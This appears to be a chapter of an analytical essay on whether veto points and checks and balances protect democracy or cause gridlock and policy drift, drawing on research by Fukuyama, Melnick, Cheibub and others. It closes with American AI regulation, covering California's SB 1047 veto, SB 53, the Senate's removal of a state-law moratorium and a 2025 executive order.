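Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party powers to investigate the executive, such as demanding documents and testimony. In Germany, similarly, a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The proposal avoids much of Miller's objection because it would let a minority expose abuses without letting it block laws.

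### Why torture is hard to stop

A ruler can also abuse power through the police and the army without changing the constitution. The political scientist Christian Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007) compared 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. Governments with more checks on the executive tended to be less repressive, but electoral participation and competition made more difference. Political conflict could overwhelm all of these effects.

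Veto points look less helpful once torture has begun. Conrad and Moore (2010) found in *What Stops the Torture?* that a state that tortured in one year had a 93 percent chance of torturing in the next. At that rate, about half would still be torturing ten years later. States rarely stopped torturing while they faced violent opposition. After the violence ended, states with popular suffrage and a free press were more likely to stop, but states with more veto points were less likely to. This is a correlation, and states with many veto points may differ in other ways.

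It has a plausible explanation, however. Torture seldom begins with a new law, so legislatures rarely get a chance to veto it. Ending it often requires new rules for interrogators and someone to enforce them, both of which veto players can block. In 2008 the US Congress passed a bill that would have prevented the CIA from waterboarding prisoners. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. President Obama imposed the restriction by executive order in January 2009, and Congress wrote it into law in 2015. To lift the restriction legally, a president would now need Congress to change the law, so the same veto points protect it.

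### Does deadlock destroy presidential democracies?

Miller's claim that obstruction helps autocrats has an older version. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz argued that presidential systems are prone to collapse. In a parliamentary system, the legislature can replace a prime minister who loses its support. In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, usually for fixed terms. When the two disagree, both can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle decides between them. The president or the army may then settle the dispute by force.

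The history of presidential government seems to support Linz. In *The New Separation of Powers*, Ackerman (2000) counted about thirty countries, mostly in Latin America, that had adopted American-style systems, and wrote that every one had broken down in this way at some time.

The political scientist José Antonio Cheibub accepts that presidential democracies have collapsed more often but offers another explanation in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007). From 1946 to 2002, presidential democracies had an expected lifespan of about 24 years and parliamentary ones about 58. But presidential systems were much more common in countries where the army had previously ruled, and democracies in such countries were fragile whatever their form of government. Once Cheibub took this history into account, the difference between the two systems largely disappeared.

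Cheibub also tested directly whether deadlock destroys democracies. Those in which the president's party lacked a majority in the legislature did not collapse more often than others. Many of these presidents formed coalitions with other parties, much as prime ministers do. The finding is strong evidence that divided government does not normally end in a coup, but it is less informative about presidents who remove checks gradually and with the voters' approval.

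### Why voters agree to remove checks

In 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed the legislature, saying that it and the courts were blocking national reconstruction, and 71 percent of people polled supported the closure. In 2009, 61 percent of Bolivian voters approved a constitution that gave their president more power. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023) cite these cases in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* to show that voters sometimes help remove the checks that are supposed to protect them.

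The economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik suggest a reason voters might remove checks on a president in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013). Checks make it hard for a president to steal public money, but a president who has not enriched himself is cheaper to bribe. If a rich elite is good at bribery, poor voters may prefer to remove the checks and accept a president who steals but carries out the policy they want.

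Suppose a president has promised a tax that would move $18 million from the rich to the poor. The president's satisfaction from money equals the square root of the amount in millions, and breaking the promise lowers satisfaction by 2 units. With checks, the president can steal nothing, so a $4 million bribe from the rich is enough to make up for breaking the promise. The rich pay it, and the poor get nothing. Without checks, the president steals $16 million, which brings 4 units of satisfaction. To make up for the 2 units lost by breaking the promise, the rich would have to raise this to 6, which would take a bribe of $20 million. That is more than the tax would cost them, so they let it pass. Even if the poor bear the entire loss from the theft, they end up $2 million better off than with checks.

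Forteza and colleagues think this explanation fits pro-poor presidents better than pro-market ones, such as Carlos Menem in Argentina. Rich elites firmly supported Menem's kind of reform, so voters had no need to protect it from the elites' bribes. The alternative explanation is that voters remove checks to end a deadlock.

Forteza and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 243 participants in a university laboratory in Uruguay. Participants played voters who did not know whether a reform would help or harm them, and they lost 80 points if the policy was wrong. In each scenario, they learned what an imaginary executive and legislature had proposed, and whether each always wanted reform, always opposed it, or knew its effect and proposed what was best.

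Participants then chose between two rules. Under checks and balances, a reform needed the agreement of both the executive and the legislature. Under special powers, the executive decided alone, but each participant had 24 points deducted, or 96 in one version, to represent corruption. Most participants saw labels that did not mention politics. The table gives the average gain from special powers when the deduction was 24 points, and the estimated share of all participants who chose them.

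| Situation | Average gain from special powers | Share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| No deadlock | −24 | 10 percent |
| Legislature always opposes reform, executive always wants it, and it is 90 percent likely to help | 40 | 41 percent |
| Legislature always opposes reform, and executive knows it will help | 56 | 59 percent |
| Legislature always opposes reform, executive always wants it, and it is 20 percent likely to help | −72 | 29 percent |
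| Executive always wants reform, and legislature knows it will do harm | −104 | 20 percent |

Deadlock made participants more likely to choose special powers, even when doing so was a very bad choice. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain this, because careless participants should have chosen special powers at least as often without deadlock, when the loss was smaller.

But about 40 percent of participants kept checks even when the executive knew that the reform would help, and many of them earned less as a result. Only 65 participants faced the reform that was 20 percent likely to help, and the effect of that deadlock is not statistically significant after accounting for similarities between people in the same session.

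The researchers also drew attention to deadlock by asking in every scenario whether there was one, though presidents who want special powers draw attention to it far more insistently. A more serious limitation is that the executive in the experiment could not use special powers to stay in office, whereas real voters who remove a check may lose the chance to restore it.

### When a precaution backfires

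Vermeule argues more generally in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) that precautions against tyranny can help to produce it. People who design a constitution to prevent tyranny tend to think about the danger of a government that is too strong. But a government too weak to deal with a crisis may lead the public to demand a dictator.

Madison made a similar point about the Dutch republic in *The Federalist 20* (1787). The provinces had to agree unanimously on the most important decisions, but the republic's leaders had sometimes broken this rule when they needed to act. Madison suspected that tyranny had grown more often from leaders overstepping a defective constitution in an emergency than from leaders fully using the large powers a constitution gave them.

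Weimar Germany is a common example. The political scientist Ferejohn describes two crises in which its normal legislative process stopped working and the government had to rule under emergency powers. Emergency rule helped end the hyperinflation of 1923. In the early 1930s it sidelined parliament, and Hitler became chancellor in 1933. However, the deadlock came mainly from parties that would not work together, and removing a veto point would not have ended it. From July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to destroy the republic, together held more than half the seats in the main chamber.

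Vermeule's argument can be put as a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose that without a check, the chance of an attempt to seize power is *a*, and every attempt succeeds. The check stops a share *s* of attempts, but the frustration it causes raises the chance of an attempt to *b*. The chance of a successful seizure is then *b*(1 − *s*), so the check lowers the risk if *b*(1 − *s*) < *a*. For example, a check that stops half of all attempts lowers the risk unless it at least doubles the chance of an attempt.

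Checks differ greatly on this test. The Senate filibuster obstructs a lot of ordinary legislation, but it could not have stopped a president from sending soldiers to the Capitol. The Korean Assembly's power to end martial law stopped an actual attempt to take power, and it never delays ordinary bills. Vermeule's warning is a good reason to be suspicious of the filibuster, but not to weaken an election authority or a legislature's control over emergencies.

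### Do voters abandon democracies that fail to deliver?

Democratic backsliding happens when an elected government dismantles democratic limits on power. If people turn to strongmen because democracy fails to give them what they want, backsliding should be most common where governments perform badly. Contributors to the *Journal of Democracy* disagree about whether it is.

Francis Fukuyama, Chris Dann and Beatriz Magaloni argue that failure to deliver is a main cause. They use data from many countries to show that a poor economy reduces citizens' trust in democracy and their support for it. They argue that when bad management leads to a major crisis, the public may lose faith in the whole political system and vote for outsiders hostile to its institutions.

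In *Beyond Performance*, Carothers and Hartnett (2025) accept that this happens in some countries but deny that it is the central explanation. Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain have poor economic records and very little trust in government, yet none has backslid. Between 2020 and 2024, income per person grew faster in the United States than in Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand. All five countries had a surge of inflation in 2022, but only the United States is now experiencing what Carothers and Hartnett call "serious democratic tremors".

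Carothers and Hartnett also point out that many of the leaders who caused backsliding were familiar politicians. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh had both been prime minister before they won the elections that preceded the backsliding. In many cases, voters chose leaders who promised to reform democracy. Carothers and Hartnett therefore ask why these leaders turned against limits on their power and why the limits failed to hold.

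Carothers and Hartnett make the stronger argument about economic growth, but people want more than growth from a government. Miller complains that Congress cannot pass popular laws, and that can be true while the economy grows. The United States also has more veto points than the other four countries in the comparison. This fits Miller's argument and is some evidence against the view that veto points are enough to protect a democracy, although five countries are too few to settle the matter.

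Miller, like Carothers and Hartnett, cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who argues that democracy "erodes from the top", through the choices of political leaders. If he is right, the frustration of ordinary voters explains too little to support Miller's account.

In Hungary the limits failed because one party could satisfy them alone. Orbán's alliance won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010 but more than two-thirds of the seats in a single-chamber parliament, enough to replace the constitution without anyone else's consent. It then put many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, so a later government with an ordinary majority would be unable to undo them.

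## Do governments with more veto points perform worse?

A law that only two-thirds of a parliament can change, like those Orbán's party passed, may stay in force long after the conditions that produced it have gone. Francis Fukuyama thinks much of American government has a similar problem. He goes further than Miller, who complains that vetoes block popular laws, and argues that a state with too many vetoes gradually loses the ability to do its job.

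### How vetoes are supposed to cause decay

Fukuyama sets out the argument in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013). He uses "political decay" to mean that a particular institution has stopped working and nobody can fix it, because some people can't imagine doing things differently and others profit from the way things are. He distinguishes this from national decline, since a country can stay rich and powerful while its institutions decay. In his later book *Political Order and Political Decay*, quoted in City Journal's *Is American Government in Decay*, he suggested that the American state works badly because it is "too institutionalized".

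The main veto points are as old as the Constitution, so in Fukuyama's account they do not cause decay on their own. For most of the twentieth century, each party contained both liberals and conservatives, and leaders could build majorities from members of both parties. Then the parties moved apart and became about equally strong. Each now had more reason to use every veto available, and usually enough seats to do so. Fukuyama's example is the government shutdown of October 2013, when one wing of the Republican Party, a minority in Congress, threatened the whole government's ability to operate.

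He compares how Britain and the United States make a budget. In Britain, Treasury officials draw it up on ministers' instructions, and the House of Commons usually approves or rejects it in a single vote within a week or two. In the United States, a budget spends months in committees, and leaders make a series of deals to win members' votes. The British method is faster, but that makes it easier for a government to make mistakes as well as to correct them. In September 2022, a British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, and ministers dropped most of the cuts within weeks.

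Fukuyama also explains why the American problem does not correct itself. Because Americans distrust government, Congress gives agencies detailed rules instead of discretion and lets people sue over how the agencies apply them. The agencies become slow and expensive, which confirms the distrust and leads to more rules. He calls this a "bad equilibrium". He doesn't think new presidential powers to get around Congress are the answer, because he says they often create as many problems as they solve.

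### Dredging a harbor and building a power line

In the 1970s the Port of Oakland, in California, planned to dredge its harbor for a new generation of larger container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal wildlife and fisheries agencies, and similar state agencies. Opponents went to court over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic material from the harbor floor. The port did not get a final plan until 1994, and the cost was many times the original estimate. Fukuyama takes the case from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. It is a strong example of delay, but some of the rejected plans might have done serious harm.

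The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought this argument to a much larger audience in 2025 with their book *Abundance*. They blame many of the obstacles to building on progressives, whose own goals include cheaper housing and clean energy. In *An Abundance Reading List*, Fukuyama agrees with them completely. He writes that California's environmental review law lets any of the state's 40 million residents sue to stop a public or private project they dislike. A new transmission line takes nearly ten years to complete, so wind power from Texas and Oklahoma cannot reach the places that need it. He also cites the political scientist Bruce Cain, who found that well-organized interest groups often capture public hearings and similar procedures.

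Most of these vetoes apply to permits and projects after a legislature has acted, and are not the ones Madison defended. Texas and California both have two legislative chambers and a governor with a veto, so the number of veto points in lawmaking cannot explain why Texas builds wind farms more easily. Fukuyama credits Texas's lighter permitting rules as well as its winds. The House, the Senate and the president also had their vetoes from the 1930s to the 1960s, when Fukuyama thinks the American state performed much better. He gave building the Hoover Dam and bringing electricity to the Upper South as examples when Bauer asked him, in *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (2026), whether any state could cope with problems as complex as America's.

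Fukuyama traces many of the newer vetoes to the 1960s and 1970s, when Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws and relied heavily on private lawsuits to enforce them. Such suits rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Removing a right to sue takes a new law, which has to get past the older veto points in the Constitution. Those veto points therefore protect the rules that delayed Oakland's harbor, although they did not block the harbor themselves. In the 2026 interview, Fukuyama suggested that the years after Trump might bring reforms of permitting and the civil service that were previously out of reach.

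### Laws that change when nobody changes them

Policy drift occurs when changing circumstances alter the effects of a law that has stayed the same. The usual example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a $10 minimum wage will after ten years buy only what $7.44 did at the start, even though nobody voted to cut it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) says that drift is most likely when parties are polarized, veto points are numerous and binding, and laws do not adjust automatically, for instance to inflation.

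In Tsebelis's theory, veto players protect any status quo that lies between their ideal points. When a law's results drift as circumstances change, though, a veto over new laws protects the old law's text much better than its results. Suppose one veto player's ideal point is 2 and another's is 8, and a law produces a result of 7. Inflation or new technology slowly moves the result down to 3. The player at 8 wants to restore it at every step, but the player at 2 refuses because the result is moving closer to 2. Both want to raise it only once it falls below 2. If it reaches 1, the player at 2 will accept nothing higher than 3, so less than half of the fall from 7 can be reversed, even though the veto players and their preferences never changed.

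Drift can also expand a policy. Galvin and Hacker studied four areas of American policy and found that drift reduced what labor law and health care policy achieved but expanded welfare and federal disability insurance. Congress eventually passed major reforms of health care and welfare, while labor law and disability insurance continued to drift. In all four areas, the groups that lost from drift looked for substitutes, often in places where their opponents could not block them. For example, some states set a minimum wage above the federal one. These substitutes leave the old law in place and create new complications.

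Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, distinguish drift from policy decay, a kind of change that hurts everyone. When a minimum wage erodes through drift, employers gain what workers lose, so employers have no reason to agree to a new law. An example of decay is the spread of cars through American cities in the early twentieth century, when thousands of children died under the old traffic rules, an outcome nobody wanted. Decay can break a deadlock because every veto player would rather have a working law.

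It also gives power to whoever writes the new law. Suppose a voter's ideal policy is 0 and a proposer's is 2, and the voter's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and 0, plus any loss of quality. The policy starts at 0 and works perfectly. If its quality then falls by 1, the voter's loss is 1, and they will accept a repaired policy at 1. If the quality falls by 1 again, the voter's loss is 2, and they will accept a repaired policy at about 1.4. After four such repairs, each of which both sides accept, the policy is at the proposer's ideal point. This example assumes that people consider only the current bargain, but Callander and Martin find the same gradual movement when people look ahead.

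Callander and Martin find that legislatures respond quickly to a sudden crisis but may let a slow one grow if one side learns of it before the other and legislators reject deals as a result. Much of American experience fits this pattern. In the autumn of 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion to deal with a financial crisis it could no longer ignore. Social Security, by contrast, has been heading toward insolvency for decades, though that delay can hardly be due to one side knowing more, since both sides know that waiting makes the problem harder to fix.

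### More places to start something

The political scientist R. Shep Melnick rejects the idea that American government is paralyzed. In *The Gridlock Illusion* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013), he writes that every veto point is also an "opportunity point". A system with many separate authorities has many places to start a policy as well as to stop one.

Smoking is his clearest example. In 1998 a bill to tax tobacco heavily and limit its advertising failed in the Senate. Soon afterward, tobacco companies agreed in a settlement with state attorneys general to pay the states about $250 billion and accept unprecedented limits on their advertising. Courts, states and Congress can also prompt one another to act. Judges suggested that disabled children might have a constitutional right to an adequate education, so states had to spend more on it. The states asked Congress for money, which it provided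 along with new rules. Those rules led to more lawsuits, which led to more spending.

Melnick also lists what Congress passed. Between 2001 and 2006, despite narrow majorities, it cut taxes three times, added a drug benefit to Medicare and gave the federal government a much larger role in schools. In 2009 and 2010 it overhauled health insurance and financial regulation. He thinks the United States responded to the financial crisis more aggressively than Europe, even though European parliamentary governments supposedly act more easily.

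Delay can also improve a law. Acid rain became a political issue in the 1970s, but Congress did nothing about it until 1990. By then it had a better method, letting companies trade permits to pollute. Melnick says this reduced pollution faster and more cheaply than the kind of rules Congress would have written in the 1970s. This is an example of the option value of waiting, but Melnick does not count the damage the pollution did in the meantime, so we can't tell whether the wait was worth it.

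His example of climate policy has held up less well. In 2013 he pointed out that nine northeastern states had agreed to cut emissions from power plants, and that the EPA was writing rules after the Supreme Court ordered it to regulate greenhouse gases. He expected the rules to be clumsy and to give Congress a reason to write something better. Congress has still not set a national limit on emissions, and in 2022 the Supreme Court narrowed the EPA's authority to regulate power plants.

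Melnick and Fukuyama agree on more of the facts than one might expect. Both use special education as an example, but Fukuyama uses it to show judges expanding a program with no way of weighing its cost against other needs. Melnick concedes that American institutions are "depressingly bad" at coordinating everything they have taken on. He also says that "delays are often temporary, but mistakes last forever", because each program creates a group that will defend it. If he is right, a system with many places to start a policy and many places to stop its repeal will accumulate laws that nobody can put in order. This answers the charge that American government does nothing, but not the charge that it cannot adapt.

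Melnick would deal with the problem by changing procedures, not the Constitution. One such change succeeded in closing military bases that members of Congress had long protected in their own districts. Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close, and once the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to reject all of them. Congress kept its veto points, but they now made the closures harder to stop, because Congress had to act to block them.

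### Can agencies keep laws up to date?

Congress can also let an agency adjust a policy as conditions change. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) argues that such delegation works well alongside supermajority rules, though Americans complain about both.

Suppose a change needs the consent of two legislators whose ideal points are −3 and 3, and each loses the square of the distance between the result and their ideal point. The current law produces a result of 0, so each loses 9. Next year, the result will drift to either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Either way, one legislator will prefer the new result and refuse to correct it. Each therefore loses either 1 or 25, an average of 13. If they instead let an agency keep the result at 0, each loses 9 for certain. They still disagree about where policy should be, but both gain from keeping it steady. Callander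 gave Andrews the example of politicians who argue over whether the top tax rate should be 39 or 33 percent but can still agree that they want to avoid wild swings in the effect of taxes.

Supermajority rules help sustain this deal, because a later majority that dislikes what the agency does cannot easily take back the agency's power. But Callander and Krehbiel find that delegation usually removes only part of the drift. The legislators who control the agenda use that control to get a better outcome for themselves, which leaves everyone else somewhat worse off.

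The legislators also have to trust the agency. If the agency wanted a result of 1 instead of 0, the legislator at −3 would expect to lose 16 and would rather put up with the drift. This is a serious limitation when the parties fight over who runs each agency. Fukuyama also complains that Congress seldom gives agencies the freedom this remedy needs and instead constrains them with detailed instructions and lawsuits. Since 2024, federal courts have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so an agency that stretches an old law to fit a new problem is more likely to lose in court. An agency that can act without Congress is also useful to a president who wants to rule by decree.

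### Do voters disagree too?

A deadlock may mean that voters have not made up their minds. Melnick notes that whenever one party seemed to be gaining full control of the federal government, voters soon took that control away, as in 1994, 2006 and 2010. They did so again in 2018 and 2022. He adds that the health care bill nearly failed in 2010 partly because the public was turning against it. If a majority for a law lasts only a year or two, a system that makes the majority wait may serve voters well.

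Fukuyama's answer draws on the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who found that politicians and activists are much more polarized than other Americans. On many issues, including abortion and the deficit, most people would accept a compromise but do not care enough to organize for one. Melnick himself mentions a limited immigration bill that had wide public support and still did not pass. Parties may also reject a deal because it would help a rival win elections. Ortner models two parties that must agree before any policy can change, and finds that concern about elections can itself lead to periods of gridlock.

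The size and stability of public support for failed bills matter more as evidence of decay than the number of bills that fail. A bill that fails because the country is evenly split is weak evidence, but one that fails for years despite steady majority support, as some gun and immigration measures have, is much better evidence.

### Growth, debt and investment

If Fukuyama is right, countries with more veto points should perform worse over time. Economists have often argued that they should perform better, because people invest more when they don't expect the rules to change.

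The best-known example is England after the revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the Crown could borrow more, and more cheaply, once it needed Parliament's consent to change what it owed, because a king who could cancel his debts alone was a bad risk. David Stasavage later showed that Parliament's veto reassured lenders only when the people who held it wanted to protect them. Borrowing was cheaper under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors, than under the Tories, who spoke for the landowners whose taxes paid the interest.

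The management scholar Witold Henisz looked for the same effect across many countries. He built an index of how hard it is for any one political actor to change policy, based on the number of independent branches with a veto and which parties control them. Countries that scored higher tended to grow faster. Each additional veto adds less to the index than the one before, so the result mostly reflects the difference between rulers who face no check and rulers who face some, and is little evidence about whether a country with three veto players would be better off with four.

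*The Real Effects of Checks and Balances*, a 2019 Banque de France working paper, avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries by using elections for governor in US states from 1978 to 2010. Some of these elections gave one party control of both the governor's office and the legislature, and others divided control. Because states vote in different years, the paper could compare companies based in a state where control had just changed with companies elsewhere at the same time. It also compared states where the candidate whose party held the legislature barely won with states where that candidate barely lost, since the outcome of such a close election is nearly random.

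In the year after a state switched to unified government, the investment rate of companies there fell by 3 to 5 percent relative to other companies. They also created fewer jobs, and their share prices became 3 percent more volatile. The drop in investment was larger for small companies, companies with most of their business in the state, and companies with expensive equipment that would be hard to sell or use elsewhere. This is what one would expect if companies were waiting to see what the new government would do before making investments they could not reverse.

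The effect lasted only one year, so the missing investment may have been postponed rather than lost. It also doesn't show whether the new government's policies were good. The prospect of a tax rise would have made investors nervous whether the state meant to repair its schools or reward its friends. Where the two parties were furthest apart, a switch to divided government reduced investment too. The paper suggests that gridlock in those states ruled out compromise and left them with laws that no longer suited them. This is close to Fukuyama's claim that checks work badly in a polarized country.

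In *Institutions and Investors*, the political scientist MacIntyre studied why investors fled some Southeast Asian countries faster than others in the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, and found harm from having either very few or very many veto players. Investors need a government that can keep its promises, which is easier with many veto players, but they also need it to respond when conditions change, which is easier with few. MacIntyre argues that the risk to investors rises rapidly if either ability is badly lacking, so a graph of risk against the number of veto players is U-shaped.

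*Political Institutions and the Economic Crisis in Thailand and Indonesia* (MacIntyre 1999) compares a country with many veto points to one with very few. In Thailand, a coalition of several quarreling parties had to agree on any response to the crisis. In Indonesia, President Suharto could announce a policy one week and drop it the next. MacIntyre argues that in both countries the political system shaped how leaders responded, and that their response badly damaged investors' confidence.

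The U shape is probably roughly right, and it reconciles the evidence for and against checks. But a few countries in one crisis cannot show where the bottom of the U lies, especially since they also differed in their banks, debts and exchange rates. The same country might need different numbers of veto players in different years, because investors may care most about a government's promises in a calm decade and about its speed in a crash.

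*Do Institutions Matter?*, a 1993 book edited by the political scientists Kent Weaver and Bert Rockman, compared the United States with parliamentary democracies and reached a more modest conclusion. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, the book found that parliamentary democracies also have most of the problems Americans blame on their Constitution, such as budget deficits. The American system produced more new ideas for individual programs, while more centralized systems were better at comprehensive reform but more likely to reverse themselves later. Electoral rules and the internal rules of legislatures mattered at least as much as whether the executive was separate from the legislature.

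### A computer model of the president's veto

Duggan, Kalandrakis and Manjunath (2008), in *Dynamics of the Presidential Veto*, used a simplified model of American government to simulate what might happen without the presidential veto. The model has a president and a single legislative chamber with five members. Policy varies from left to right and along a second dimension that does not divide the parties. In each four-year term, a member of the majority party proposes a policy. It passes if three legislators and the president agree, or if four legislators agree without the president. Otherwise, the old policy continues. Each party's chances of winning the presidency and the legislature are based on American elections between 1944 and 2004.

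Duggan and colleagues then changed the veto and calculated how a voter in the political center would fare. The typical legislators of the two parties are at a distance of 1 on either side of this voter. The voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the center.

| Rule | Voter's average loss | Average change in policy per term |
|---|---|---|
| No presidential veto | 1.09 | 1.03 |
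| Veto that four of five legislators can override | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Veto that nobody can override | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The voter in the center does worst when the president has no veto. The paper's tables, introduction and conclusion all support this, although its abstract states the opposite. Without a veto, each new majority moves policy well to its own side, and the voter loses from every swing. With a veto, the president often forces a compromise. The voter does best when the president faces a narrow majority of the other party, which is also when policy moves least.

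These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It places each party's presidents only half as far from the center as its legislators, because presidents have to win a national election. A moderate president's veto helps a moderate voter, but the benefit could shrink or disappear if presidents were more extreme than legislators. The model also allows a policy's effects to shift only slightly from one term to the next unless somebody changes the policy, which almost rules out drift, the main way that vetoes do harm in Fukuyama's account. The simulation does show that large swings in policy can hurt people in the middle, and that counting gridlock as a failure ignores this harm.

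### Why these comparisons settle so little

The conditions that lead a country to adopt veto points can also affect how well it is governed. Belgium and Northern Ireland adopted group vetoes because their communities did not trust each other, and that distrust would have made them hard to govern under any rules. If such places perform badly, the cause may be the distrust rather than the vetoes. A country may also be able to tolerate slow government because it is already rich. The Banque de France paper largely solves this problem by using close elections, but only for the effect of which party controls a state, since the state's constitution stays the same.

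Researchers also differ in what they count as a veto point. Henisz's index combines branches of government with party control, while the Banque de France paper records only whether one party holds both branches. *The Asian Economic Crisis and Bureaucratic Development* (2007) adds the bureaucracy to Tsebelis's list of veto players, so the same Asian government can have more veto players in one study than in another. None of these measures includes the 40 million Californians who can sue to stop a building. A study that counted only vetoes over legislation would rate California and Texas about the same and miss the difference that matters most to Klein and Thompson.

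Many of the most important effects of a veto are also invisible, because nobody can measure the harm or benefit that a blocked law would have caused. Drift is similarly hard to study. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) note in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that it consists of inaction that is difficult to see, which makes it hard to prove. Unlike the stocks that Csaszar's mutual funds passed over, a bill that dies in committee has no market price, and the record of enacted laws contains little information about it.

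Andrews asked Callander whether the United States would have been better off without its combination of gridlock and independent agencies. Callander said it was hard to tell, but that the country had turned out rich, healthy and prosperous. Denmark and New Zealand have also turned out that way, and each has a single legislative chamber.

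## Do existing veto points slow advanced AI, or only laws about it?

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful AI model. When a veto point blocks AI legislation, the existing rules stay in place, and companies keep building stronger systems under them every few months. The technology therefore moves further ahead of the rules each time a bill fails, which is an unusually fast case of policy drift.

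Some existing veto points slow the technology itself, because models need data centers, and data centers need land, electricity and permits. President Trump's order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told his advisers to draft a national AI law that would override state ones but exempted state laws on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. But a county that turns down a data center is usually judging its noise or use of water and power, and the company can try another county. Such vetoes make AI more expensive to build but don't make any particular model safer.

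### One governor against two chambers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to the California Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The Hill reported that developers would have had to test powerful models before releasing them. They would also have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

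Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The bill had passed both chambers, but one veto was enough to leave the companies that opposed it as free as before. Two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden Newsom, which KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* notes rarely happens.

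Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Size is a crude measure of danger, but the veto left models of every size without the rules, so the bill's narrowness was a better reason to extend it than to reject it. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied in a statement from his office that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", given Congress's paralysis.

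The veto mostly delayed regulation. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not prescribe tests. Wiener had moved toward what Newsom would accept, much as proposers do in Hirsch and Shotts's model. Defenders of the veto can say that California ended up with a law that more of the industry could accept. But the state went a year without one, and the duties it then imposed were weaker. By September 2026 Newsom himself had signed an order to speed up a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

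### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the US House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the provision was there. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the bill became law without it.

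This is an excellent example for defenders of veto points. The House had approved a major change that at least one member who voted for the bill had not noticed, and the Senate removed it. If the United States had only a House of Representatives, the moratorium would probably have become law. The vote total exaggerates the opposition, though, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed. The case also doesn't support the filibuster, because a simple majority could pass or amend this kind of budget bill.

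The companies that wanted relief from state rules lost this time. The Senate's vote, like Newsom's veto, preserved the legal status quo, but here the status quo included the states' power to regulate, so states could still restrain the technology.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were looking for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws. Congress again passed no such measure. A separate bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so in this dispute the filibuster protects state regulation too.

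A deadlocked Congress therefore doesn't leave AI entirely without rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning not to. This supports Melnick's point that the American system has many places to start a policy. xAI, Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to suspend a California law requiring companies to disclose what is in their training data, but the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the appeal.

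### Acting without Congress

Trump responded to the failures in Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order could not repeal state AI laws, so it pressured states to drop them. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed other agencies to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants, and two independent regulators to take first steps toward overriding state rules.

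The order describes this as a stopgap until Congress sets a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its rationale is that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for new companies. That is a reasonable argument for a national law, but a weaker one for acting without such a law, because Congress had just considered a moratorium and removed it. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

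Pressure can work without that authority. The order singled out for criticism a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive, but the companies that the old law would have burdened benefited without a vote in Congress.

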